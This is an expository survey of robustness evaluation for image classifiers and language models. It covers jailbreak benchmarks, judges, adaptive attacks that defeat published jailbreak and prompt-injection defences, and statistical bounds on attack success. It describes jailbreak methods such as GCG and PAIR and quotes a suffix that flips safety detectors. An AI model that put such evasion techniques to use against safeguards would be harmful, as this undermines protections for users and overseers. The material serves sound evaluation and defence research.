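# Attack-specific and attack-agnostic robustness evaluation of large models, and what each can certify

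## What robustness evaluation tries to measure

Robustness evaluation measures how well a machine-learning model withstands inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. The field first developed around image classifiers, which assign a label such as "dog" to a picture, and has since turned to large language models, which write an answer to a text prompt. Attack-specific evaluation runs a chosen set of attacks on the model and counts how many succeed, or records how large a change each success needed. Attack-agnostic evaluation runs no attack and computes a score or a bound from properties of the model. Both approaches produce a number, often in the same units, so readers can easily mistake one kind of result for the other.

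### An altered picture and an altered prompt

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found the change by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different images, misclassify the image, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

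The best-known picture of this kind comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attack changed each pixel value in a photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) records.

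*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) altered prompts by adding irrelevant sentences to maths problems. One problem asks for the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 flips of a fair coin, given that the first two flips came up heads. The right answer is 7/128, because the ten remaining flips must contain at least eight heads, which happens in 56 of 1,024 cases. Adding a sentence about how much cats sleep changed the model's answer to 7/32, four times the correct value.

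One wrong answer is poor evidence of how often a model goes wrong, though. Rajeev and colleagues added the cat sentence to a sample of 225 problems and found that DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, made no more errors than it did without the sentence. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs made 1.24 times as many errors with the sentence as without it. A suggestive question about the size of the answer doubled R1's error rate. Later models have the same kind of weakness. In *Seirênes* (2026), one model learned to write misleading hints for maths problems, and those hints also lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The hints contain false reasoning steps, so they are a much stronger intervention than a remark about cats.

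### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the changes an attacker may make to an input and the attacker's knowledge and budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a claim without one is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If the changes have no limit, for example, an attacker can refute the claim by replacing a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon, even though the label should then change. They also ask for the attacker's goal, which may be to produce any wrong label or one particular wrong label.

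Researchers usually divide attackers by knowledge into white-box attackers, who know the model and its parameters completely, and black-box attackers, who can at most send inputs and look at outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Robustness against such an attacker implies robustness against a less informed one, but not vice versa. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computing effort to the specification, which matters because a longer search can find failures that a shorter one missed.

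For images, the permitted changes are usually all those below some distance $\epsilon$ from the original. Write $x$ for the original image and $x+\delta$ for the altered one, where $\delta$ lists the change to every pixel value. Two distances are common:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. The panda's alteration has an L-infinity size of 0.007. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 0.007 gives an L2 size of about 2.7. Because the same alteration has such different sizes under the two distances, a radius of 0.5 in one is not comparable to a radius of 0.5 in the other.

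A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel value can. In *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure an attack by the number of tokens it changes (the L0 distance) or by the length of the suffix it adds to the prompt. The cat sentence is a suffix of roughly a dozen tokens.

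All these distances are proxies for what people care about, which is whether the right answer stays the same while the input changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not confine themselves to small L2 or L-infinity changes. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails under such tight limits will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones. Passing the test is necessary for robustness against real attackers, but it is far from enough to establish it.

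### Bounds from above and from below

For a given input, the quantity at the centre of all this is the minimum adversarial perturbation, the smallest change that makes the model fail on it. If $c(x)$ is the label the model gives to a correctly classified image $x$, then

$$\Delta_{\min}(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : c(x+\delta)\neq c(x)\}.$$

*DeepFool* (2015) calls this number the robustness of the classifier at $x$. The corresponding quantity for a whole test set is worst-case accuracy at budget $\epsilon$, the share of inputs that the model gets right and whose minimum adversarial perturbation is larger than $\epsilon$.

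Evaluators usually cannot compute either quantity exactly. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with average performance, which can be estimated from a few hundred or a few thousand random samples. A worst case depends on the single worst permitted input, which a random sample will probably miss. Evaluators therefore approach the true value from above and below.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change to an input that makes the model fail. If the model fails on an altered input at distance 0.5 from the original, the minimum distance is at most 0.5. This bound holds however simple the attack was, and even if nobody understands why it worked, because anyone with access to the model can run the same input again and confirm the failure.

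A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated set makes the model fail. The largest distance up to which the proof holds is the certified radius, which is a lower bound on the minimum distance to a failing input. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it is much harder to obtain than an upper bound. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that any attack that finds a failing input supplies an upper bound, while a lower bound is "not easy to find".

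An attack that fails gives neither bound. The search may have come up empty because no failing input exists, or because it looked in the wrong places. Chen and colleagues give an example. They attacked safety detectors, which are classifiers that label a prompt as harmful or harmless, behind defences that randomly alter the prompt before the detector reads it. With 20 tokens of suffix to play with, the attack still failed on more than 60% of the prompts. Yet the short suffix "do not answer this question" can flip a detector's verdict from harmful to harmless. They concluded that failing inputs may well exist and that the randomness had thrown the search off. (One could object that a prompt with that ending really is less harmful, so the flip is no error. That is a problem with the threat model: 20 tokens are enough to change what a prompt asks for.)

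Suppose, then, that for one image an attack succeeds at distance 0.5 and a certificate holds up to 0.2. Both are correct, and together they give

$$0.2 < \Delta_{\min} \le 0.5.$$

The model is safe on this image at a budget of 0.1 and broken at 0.6, but its robustness at 0.3 is unknown. A better attack might succeed at 0.35 and a tighter proof might reach 0.3, which would narrow the interval without contradicting either earlier result. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term certification gap for the share of correctly classified inputs that remain undecided in this way at a given budget.

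Suppose that instead of a certificate we have a statistical estimate of the lower bound, and it is 0.6. The estimate must be wrong, because an attack has already found a failing input at 0.5. An estimate of 0.4 would be consistent with that attack but could still be wrong, since the true minimum could be 0.25. Overshooting is a known risk of estimation, but a certificate of 0.6 alongside a successful attack at 0.5 would be more alarming. It would mean that there was a mistake in the proof or the code, or that the two numbers used different distances.

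Worst-case accuracy on a whole test set can be bounded in the same way. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still handles correctly under the attacks tried. Because those attacks can miss failures, worst-case accuracy lies between the share of inputs with a certificate for their correct label and the robust accuracy. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a small network for reading handwritten digits that errs on 4.2% of unaltered test images, and proves that no attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can push the error above 35%. Worst-case accuracy is therefore at least 65%. If the best known attack produced errors on 15% of the images (a made-up figure), the worst-case error would be between 15% and 35%. The proof covers only those test images, and Carlini and colleagues stress that such results prove nothing about new ones.

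### Four kinds of claim

The simplest claim in robustness evaluation is that a model fails on a specific input within the threat model. Finding such an input proves that failures exist but doesn't establish how common they are, as the cat sentence showed.

Repeated random trials can put a statistical bound on a failure rate. If testers draw a million inputs at random and see no failure, they can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate, under that way of drawing inputs, is below about 3 in a million. This guarantee limits how often random inputs cause failures, but an attacker does not draw inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, while an attacker needs to find only one.

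An estimated bound concerns the minimum perturbation itself but is not proven. Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score samples how steeply a model's output changes near an input and extrapolates from those samples to the steepest slope. If the true steepest slope is greater than the estimate, the score can exceed the true minimum perturbation.

A proved bound is a certificate. It may hold outright, as the proof for the digit classifier does, or with a stated probability. Randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the average or majority result, gives certificates of the second kind. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the trade-off between the two. Methods that analyze the network's structure need access to its parameters and typically suit smaller models. Sampling works on any model but needs many runs for every input.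 A certificate at 99.9% confidence allows a 0.1% chance that an unlucky sample produced an unjustified certificate, which is different from a 0.1% chance that an attack succeeds.

### Why language models are harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. This is partly because of the input. An attack on an image can change every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the error, but tokens cannot be changed by small amounts, so automated search works less well. Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still find failures that automated methods miss. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on an image classifier. Checking every input is infeasible, because a vocabulary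 of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ different suffixes of length 20. The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since inserting a single "not" can reverse a request.

The limit on how much an attacker can change the input is also much harder to justify for language model safety rules. Researchers settled on small changes for images because a larger change can alter the correct label, as when a cat is replaced with a dog. A safety rule forbids an answer whatever the prompt. An attacker who wants that answer has no reason to stay within three tokens of any particular wording, so a certificate for all prompts within three tokens of one harmful request doesn't cover rewordings that change more than three tokens.

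A classifier's label can be checked against a known label, and the coin problem is nearly as easy to check. A free-text reply to a dangerous request has no such reference, so a judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, must decide whether the reply counts as a failure. Early evaluations searched the reply for set phrases, but most now use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the content is harmless. Attackers can also fool judges. And a defence that filters answers with something similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score because the judge overlooks the same failures as the filter.

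*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labellers. The humans rated 6,642 answers that a first judge had marked as harmful, and agreed on 1,437 of them, about 22%. The answers came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, one of which was simply asking. Four other judges from the literature rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. One of them scored 45% on answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain requests. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported attack success rate (the share of attempts, or of test prompts, on which an attack obtains the forbidden result) ranked lowest after a correction for false alarms. That attack tries many variants of each prompt, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

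The title overstates the finding a little. The labellers saw only answers that a judge had flagged, so the sample mostly lacked the plain refusals that any judge gets right, and judge accuracy across all answers would be higher. The sample also left out harmful answers that the first judge missed. But the flagged answers are the ones counted in an attack success rate, so the finding is relevant to the figure published in evaluations.

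Doubts about the judge matter least for a single discovered failure, because a person can read the answer and check it. Any rate calculated from the judge's verdicts includes its errors, and a proof about those verdicts has the same problem. Chen and colleagues describe a certificate for a language model's answers that would guarantee a minimum probability that a "judgment oracle" returns 1 for safe rather than 0 for unsafe. If the oracle mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, the answer is still harmful even when the mathematics is correct. They doubt that this approach can currently yield a practical bound, and instead certify a safety detector that classifies prompts.

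## Testing a model against a chosen set of attacks

An attack-specific evaluation begins with a set of inputs, such as photographs with known labels or requests that a language model should refuse. The evaluator then chooses the attacks, the changes they may make, the computation they may use and, for a language model, the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. The result is a robust accuracy or an attack success rate.

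Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the attack success rate for one forbidden behaviour $y$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big).$$

The attack produces the prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the model $f$ answers each with $T$ tokens, and the judge $c$ returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator chooses everything on the right-hand side except the model, and even the choice of $T$ can affect the result. Mazeika and colleagues could change the success rate by up to 30% by varying only $T$ when they used the phrase-matching judges from earlier papers.

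### Image classifiers

Many image attacks build on a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to a wrong answer. At each step the search works out which way to nudge every pixel to raise the loss, moves the image a little in that direction, and pulls it back if it has left the permitted set $S$:

$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\big).$$

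Here $\eta$ is the step size and $P_S$ is the projection back onto $S$. The evaluator has to choose the step size and the loss, and a bad choice of either can make a fragile model look robust, as Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

The usual loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If $p_y$ is extremely close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the model's raw class scores by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted label, and an attack that had been nearly useless began to find failures. This problem, in which a model's gradients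 don't help an attack find failures that exist, is called gradient masking.

Their remedy was a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. Write $z_y$ for the score of the correct class and $z_{\pi_1}\ge z_{\pi_2}\ge z_{\pi_3}$ for the three highest scores. The new loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Dividing every score by 100 divides the top and bottom of the fraction by 100, so the loss stays the same. Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models. Under the most effective version of ordinary PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.84% with the usual loss and 50.47% with the new one, so over four points of apparent robustness came from the choice of loss. A version that adjusts its own step size lowered the average to 48.53%.

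Croce and Hein combined two of these self-adjusting searches, one for each loss, with two existing attacks. One of the existing attacks searches for the nearest point with a different label. The other, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it. The combined package, AutoAttack, has nothing for the user to tune. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and said explicitly that it was not a definitive one.

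*RobustBench* (2020) became the public leaderboard for such results. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it listed more than 120 defences by then, and gave the best known accuracy for each next to AutoAttack's figure because other attacks may find failures that AutoAttack misses. Researchers still use both tools. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) chose AutoAttack for its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind. *VanillaBench* also notes that the leaderboard has no ordinary models for comparison, so a reader can't see how much accuracy a robust model loses on unaltered images. The newest robust models lose less than early ones did, but the loss is still substantial.

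A leaderboard entry also covers only one budget, the largest change an attack may make to an image. For CIFAR-10 the conventional L-infinity budget is 8/255, or eight of the smallest steps in an 8-bit image. Suppose attacks on four test images first succeed at distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 against one model, and at 0.05, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 against another (made-up figures). At a budget of 0.2, the first model has a robust accuracy of 75% and the second 50%. At 0.5, the first falls to 25% and the second stays at 50%, so the ranking reverses.

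The remedy is to report robust accuracy at every budget. If $d(x_i)$ is the smallest change with which any attack broke image $i$, the robustness-perturbation curve is

$$\rho(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[\,d(x_i)>\epsilon\,],$$

the share of images that no attack broke with a change of size $\epsilon$ or less. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, estimated such curves for 30 robust models, 20 of them for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They used minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error instead of any error within a fixed budget. One run then supplies a point for every budget at once. Because each distance is an upper bound on the minimum adversarial perturbation, the measured curve lies on or above the true one, and extra searching can only lower it.

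Different attacks do best on different images, so Scionis and colleagues combined attacks into ensembles and kept the smallest distance that any member found. An algorithm built each ensemble step by step, choosing the improvement with the largest gain per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. It learned the mix on 17 models, and the researchers tested the result on the other 13. At 12,000 queries, the ensembles came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best available curve on all 13 models under L1 (the sum of all the changes), on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity. This comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because the best available curve comes from the same seven search methods that they draw on.

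Comparing robust accuracy at AutoAttack's own budgets is a harder test. The ensembles lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average under L2, but by 0.2 points less under L-infinity, the distance most of the field has studied. The largest L2 difference among the 13 models was on an ImageNet model, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble.

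A bigger problem for the leaderboard is that its rankings depend on the attack budget. When Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. They propose ranking models by the area under each model's curve over the whole range of budgets. This avoids choosing a single budget, but it averages over budgets that may not matter equally, and someone still has to choose the distance. The CIFAR-10 model that came first under L-infinity came sixteenth under L2. The ensembles also contain only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that a model with masked gradients would get a misleadingly good curve.

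### Jailbreak benchmarks

Attack-specific evaluations of language models usually test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Mazeika and colleagues surveyed this literature and found at least nine evaluation set-ups, with so little overlap that nobody could say which attack was strongest. They proposed HarmBench as a common set-up. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 that include an image. A hundred of the text behaviours test whether a model reproduces copyrighted material, and another hundred come with background documents, which make a search engine a poor substitute for the model.

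In the evaluation, an attack turns each behaviour into test prompts, the model answers with a standard length of 512 tokens, and a classifier decides whether the answer carries out the behaviour. For copyright behaviours, a program instead compares the answer with the protected text. Developers may tune on 100 of the behaviours but not on the other 410. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. No attack worked on every model, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were not more robust than smaller ones.

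In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) left the choice of attacks open, because a fair test of a defence may need an attack built for it. They standardized the behaviours, the defences, the judge and the format for submitting results. Submitters supply the successful prompts so that others can rerun them. The benchmark has 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. For example, a request for a plan for a fake charity has a counterpart that asks which businesses have misused donations. Without the harmless behaviours, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) complain that most papers on defences still don't report how often the defended model refuses harmless requests.

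A standard set of attacks quickly becomes outdated. Of the 34 representative jailbreak methods listed in *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 25 date from 2024 or 2025. *SoK* also objects to using attack success rate as the sole measure, because an attack can have a high rate in one run and fail to reproduce it in the next, and two attacks with equal rates can exploit different weaknesses that need different repairs. It tests 13 attacks and 5 defences on a wider set of measures, including stability between runs and success on other models, and reports that the results often contradicted the conclusions from success rates alone.

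### How the set-up changes the score

Beyer and colleagues ran one attack, GCG, on Llama-3.1-8B several times with small differences in implementation. GCG searches for a short suffix that makes the model comply. The versions differed in the template that wraps the user's message, the tokens allowed in the suffix, and the model's numerical precision. A careful researcher might have written any of them. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but it was 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A separate mistake in handling invisible whitespace, on an older Llama model, cut the rate by 28%. This kind of bug is hard to notice because the whitespace doesn't appear in the printed answer.

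The figures also rest on few prompts. Beyer and colleagues found papers with as few as 40, and even with 150 prompts, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 42% and 58%. One reason for using so few is the compute some attacks need. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes for a single prompt. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal, needs at most 60 answers from the target. A table that gives both attacks' success rates without the compute they need is therefore misleading. It is also misleading to mix attacks that get one try per prompt with attacks that keep trying until the judge reports a success, since repeated attempts alone raise the rate.

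The system message deserves more attention than it usually gets, because deployed models nearly always have one. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, generated attack prompts against seven open-weight models in their default state. They then sent the same prompts to each model with an ordinary system message that described a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted, and didn't mention safety. One attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% on Llama-2-7B, while another's fell from 54% to as little as 2% on Llama-3.1-8B. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than in the default state. Harmful requests without an attack never succeeded in any state, so the personalities alone did not stop the models from refusing.

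A personality's effect on safety depended on the attack. On Llama-2-7B, the conscientious message raised one attack's success rate by 56 points and another's by 4, and did not change a third's. Role descriptions of the kind users share had similar effects. Fifteen of them changed a starting rate of 14% by between −10 and +50 points.

In this experiment, a rise in the attack success rate is more informative than a fall, because it consists of new failures that anyone can reproduce. A fall shows only that prompts tuned for the default state don't work in the new one, and an attacker who searched again in the new state might find prompts that do. Park and colleagues reasonably kept the prompts fixed to isolate the effect of the system message, but this makes the 2% on Llama-3.1-8B poor evidence of safety.

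### How the judge changes the score

Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 pairs of prompts and answers. The experts agreed with each other about 95% of the time. A judge that searched for set phrases agreed with the majority on 56% of the pairs and wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless ones. The original Llama Guard, a purpose-built safety classifier, missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. Llama-3-70B, a general model given suitable instructions, did best, agreeing with the majority on 90.7%. The near-chance results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are not directly comparable, because they came only from answers that a judge had already flagged.

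Errors of this kind affect some attacks and models more than others, so switching judges can change which model looks safest. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and by up to 24% between models, even among models derived from the same Mistral 7B.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven small open-weight models and found that the models' ranking depended heavily on how the answers were scored. A phrase-matching judge gave Llama-3.1-8B the highest success rate, 40.8%. A language model that read the content gave it the second lowest, 18.4%, and gave Mistral-7B the highest, 62.0%. These figures include answers that were only partly harmful. If only fully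 harmful answers count, Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest rate, 0.4%.

Much of the discrepancy came from punctuation. The phrase list contained refusals with straight apostrophes, and Llama-3.1-8B often used curly ones. At least 49 of its 102 supposed jailbreaks were refusals that the list failed to match. The second judge is also a weak standard, because it was given only the first 500 characters of each answer and was itself one of the seven models under test, Phi-4-14B. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found far less harm than it had reported. The study is good evidence that an unvalidated judge can badly distort a robustness ranking, but it doesn't reliably show which model is most robust.

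### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates robustness

The attacks tried can miss failures, so if the judge makes no mistakes, the measured success rate is a lower bound on what the best possible attacker would achieve. Chao and colleagues make this point about the common shortcut of finding attack prompts using an undefended model and replaying them against a defended one.

A stored set of attack prompts is also a weak test because the prompts come from searches against older models, and the developers of a new defence have often seen them or even trained on them. A low attack success rate may then show only that the defence blocks those particular prompts.

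Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A prompt injection is text that a third party plants in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. In the original evaluations, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. The team attacked each defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence or tuned on its responses, and used plenty of computation. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning and an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes changes, and also ran a competition for human attackers with over 500 participants. They checked the successes by hand to make sure that the attacks had not merely fooled the judge.

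| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers; StruQ | 100% for both |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters text with a separate detector | Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | above 90% for all three |
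| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

The defences Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, and MetaSecAlign reportedly let through 2%. Against MELON, an attacker who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and knowing how it worked raised that to 95%.

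Human participants did even better, succeeding on every task in a selected subset, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of them. The human result pools the efforts of several hundred people, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the search. In image classification, by contrast, automated attacks that take little compute find failures far more effectively than people do, which is why a packaged tool such as AutoAttack could become a standard there. No equally dependable package exists for language models.

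These numbers can't be used to rank the defences or judge how much effort each break took, since each defence faced its own benchmark and the attack that the team thought most likely to work. Nasr and colleagues defend the generous budget by arguing that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day, while Beyer and colleagues want attacks compared at equal budgets. Searching as hard as possible is the right way to learn whether a defence has failures at all, but to learn whether it makes attacks harder, which can be useful in practice, an evaluator has to hold the effort constant and report it. Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attackers.

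The objection to fixed sets also applies to some developers' publications. Nasr and colleagues cite 2025 documents from Meta's Llama team and from xAI among the evaluations that rely on prompts from earlier work. Large laboratories also have much bigger private test sets, but they use public ones so that outsiders can compare results. Beyer and colleagues calculate that key results in one such laboratory's paper would have been statistically inconclusive on the public data alone. A developer's statement that a model resisted 99% of jailbreak attempts therefore means little until the reader knows whether the prompts were reused or came from a new search against that model, how long any search ran, which system message was used and who judged the answers.

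### What attack-based testing does well

Attacks are still a useful way to test a model, because they need very little access to it. Square Attack uses only a classifier's outputs, and several jailbreak methods need only the text of the model's answers. Nasr and colleagues tested Model Armor, a proprietary Google product, from its confidence scores and verdicts, without access to its parameters. Attacks also test the system as people use it, with its filters and system message in place.

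More searching can only lower a model's robustness curve, because it can't undo a successful attack. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. If a low-compute search already puts a new model's curve below the curve that a high-compute search produced for an established model, they can judge the new model less robust without searching further. This assumes that the established model's curve will stay where it is, though a better attack could lower it too.

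Unlike a single robustness score, attacks also produce specific inputs on which the model fails. Mazeika and colleagues say this is why companies attack their own models before release, since it lets them find and repair weaknesses. Chao and colleagues published their collection of successful prompts partly as training material for such repairs.

But fixing the failures on the list can leave the weakness behind them in place. Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed collection of attacks didn't protect against new ones. In image classification, the training that works keeps searching for new attacks against the current model, and even then it protects only against the kind of attack used in the search. Mazeika and colleagues used a similar approach to train a language model, R2D2, against GCG. Beyer and colleagues report that R2D2 also resists other attacks fairly well if they aim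 at the same target text, but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language.

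## What attack results can guarantee statistically

Failed attacks prove nothing about inputs the attacker didn't try. They can still support a guarantee about how often a fixed procedure succeeds, rather than about whether a failing input exists. The procedure has to specify everything that could affect the outcome, including how testers draw the prompts, which attack they run with what settings, and who judges the answers. Let $p$ be the probability that the attack succeeds in one run of this procedure. Testers can't observe $p$ directly, but they can use the results to put an upper bound on it.

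### A limit from zero successes

If the runs are independent, $n$ runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. At 95% confidence, testers rule out every value of $p$ that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 2.996$. A thousand runs without a success give a limit of 0.3%. Beyer and colleagues note that the usual jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts. A defence that stops every attack on 100 prompts could still fail on up to 3% of similar ones, and one that stops every attack on 500 could still fail on up to 0.6%.

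When some attacks succeed, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson interval (1934). Its upper limit after $x$ successes is the value of $p$ at which the chance of $x$ or fewer successes is 5%. One success in a thousand runs raises the limit from 0.30% to 0.47%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which allows for error at both ends. At 95% confidence, its upper limit is about $3.7/n$ when no attack succeeds, so a thousand runs without a success give a limit of 0.37% with the two-sided version and 0.30% with the one-sided version.

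The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses. If a developer tests 20 defences that all have a true failure rate of 0.3%, about one of them will show no failures in a thousand runs by chance. Publishing only that defence's record would be misleading, even though the arithmetic is correct.

Nazeri and colleagues apply the interval to a single fixed prompt, where the only randomness is in the model's choice of words. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. In their example, a model gave no harmful answers to a prompt at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, so a limit calculated at 0.7 doesn't apply at 1.0.

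They also propose a different kind of bound, for cases where harmful answers are too rare to turn up in random samples. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and anyone with access to these probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of a complete answer. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers found by a directed search gives a lower bound on the total probability of harm. If the judge is right, this bound is certain, because any harmful answers the search missed would only add to the total. The bound can therefore prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

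### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each of $N$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

At $p=0.3\%$ per attempt, an attacker who makes $N=1{,}000$ attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matches the confidence level because both calculations use the same equation, $(1-p)^{1000}=0.05$. Testers can't rule out a 95% chance of success for an attacker who makes as many attempts as they have clean runs, however many they collect. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker's chance is at most 5%, they need $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.95\approx 58$ times as many clean runs as the attacker has attempts, or about 58,000 runs for 1,000 attempts.

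This arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same chance, but some prompts are much easier to break than others. If an attempt on prompt $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the expected share of $m$ prompts broken after $N$ attempts on each is

$$S(N)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-p_i)^N\big].$$

Suppose two models both have an average attack success rate of 0.3% per attempt. On the first, every prompt has a rate of 0.3%. On the second, 3% of prompts have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of zero. One attempt per prompt gives the same expected result on both models, but after 1,000 attempts per prompt, the attacker has broken about 95% of the prompts on the first model and 3% on the second.

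For a given average rate, differences between prompts can only lower $S(N)$. But the second model isn't safer against every attacker. An attacker who wants an answer to one of its weak prompts needs about ten attempts on average. An attacker who would accept any success can send a new random prompt each time. Only the average rate matters then, so the chance of at least one success after 1,000 attempts is again 95%.

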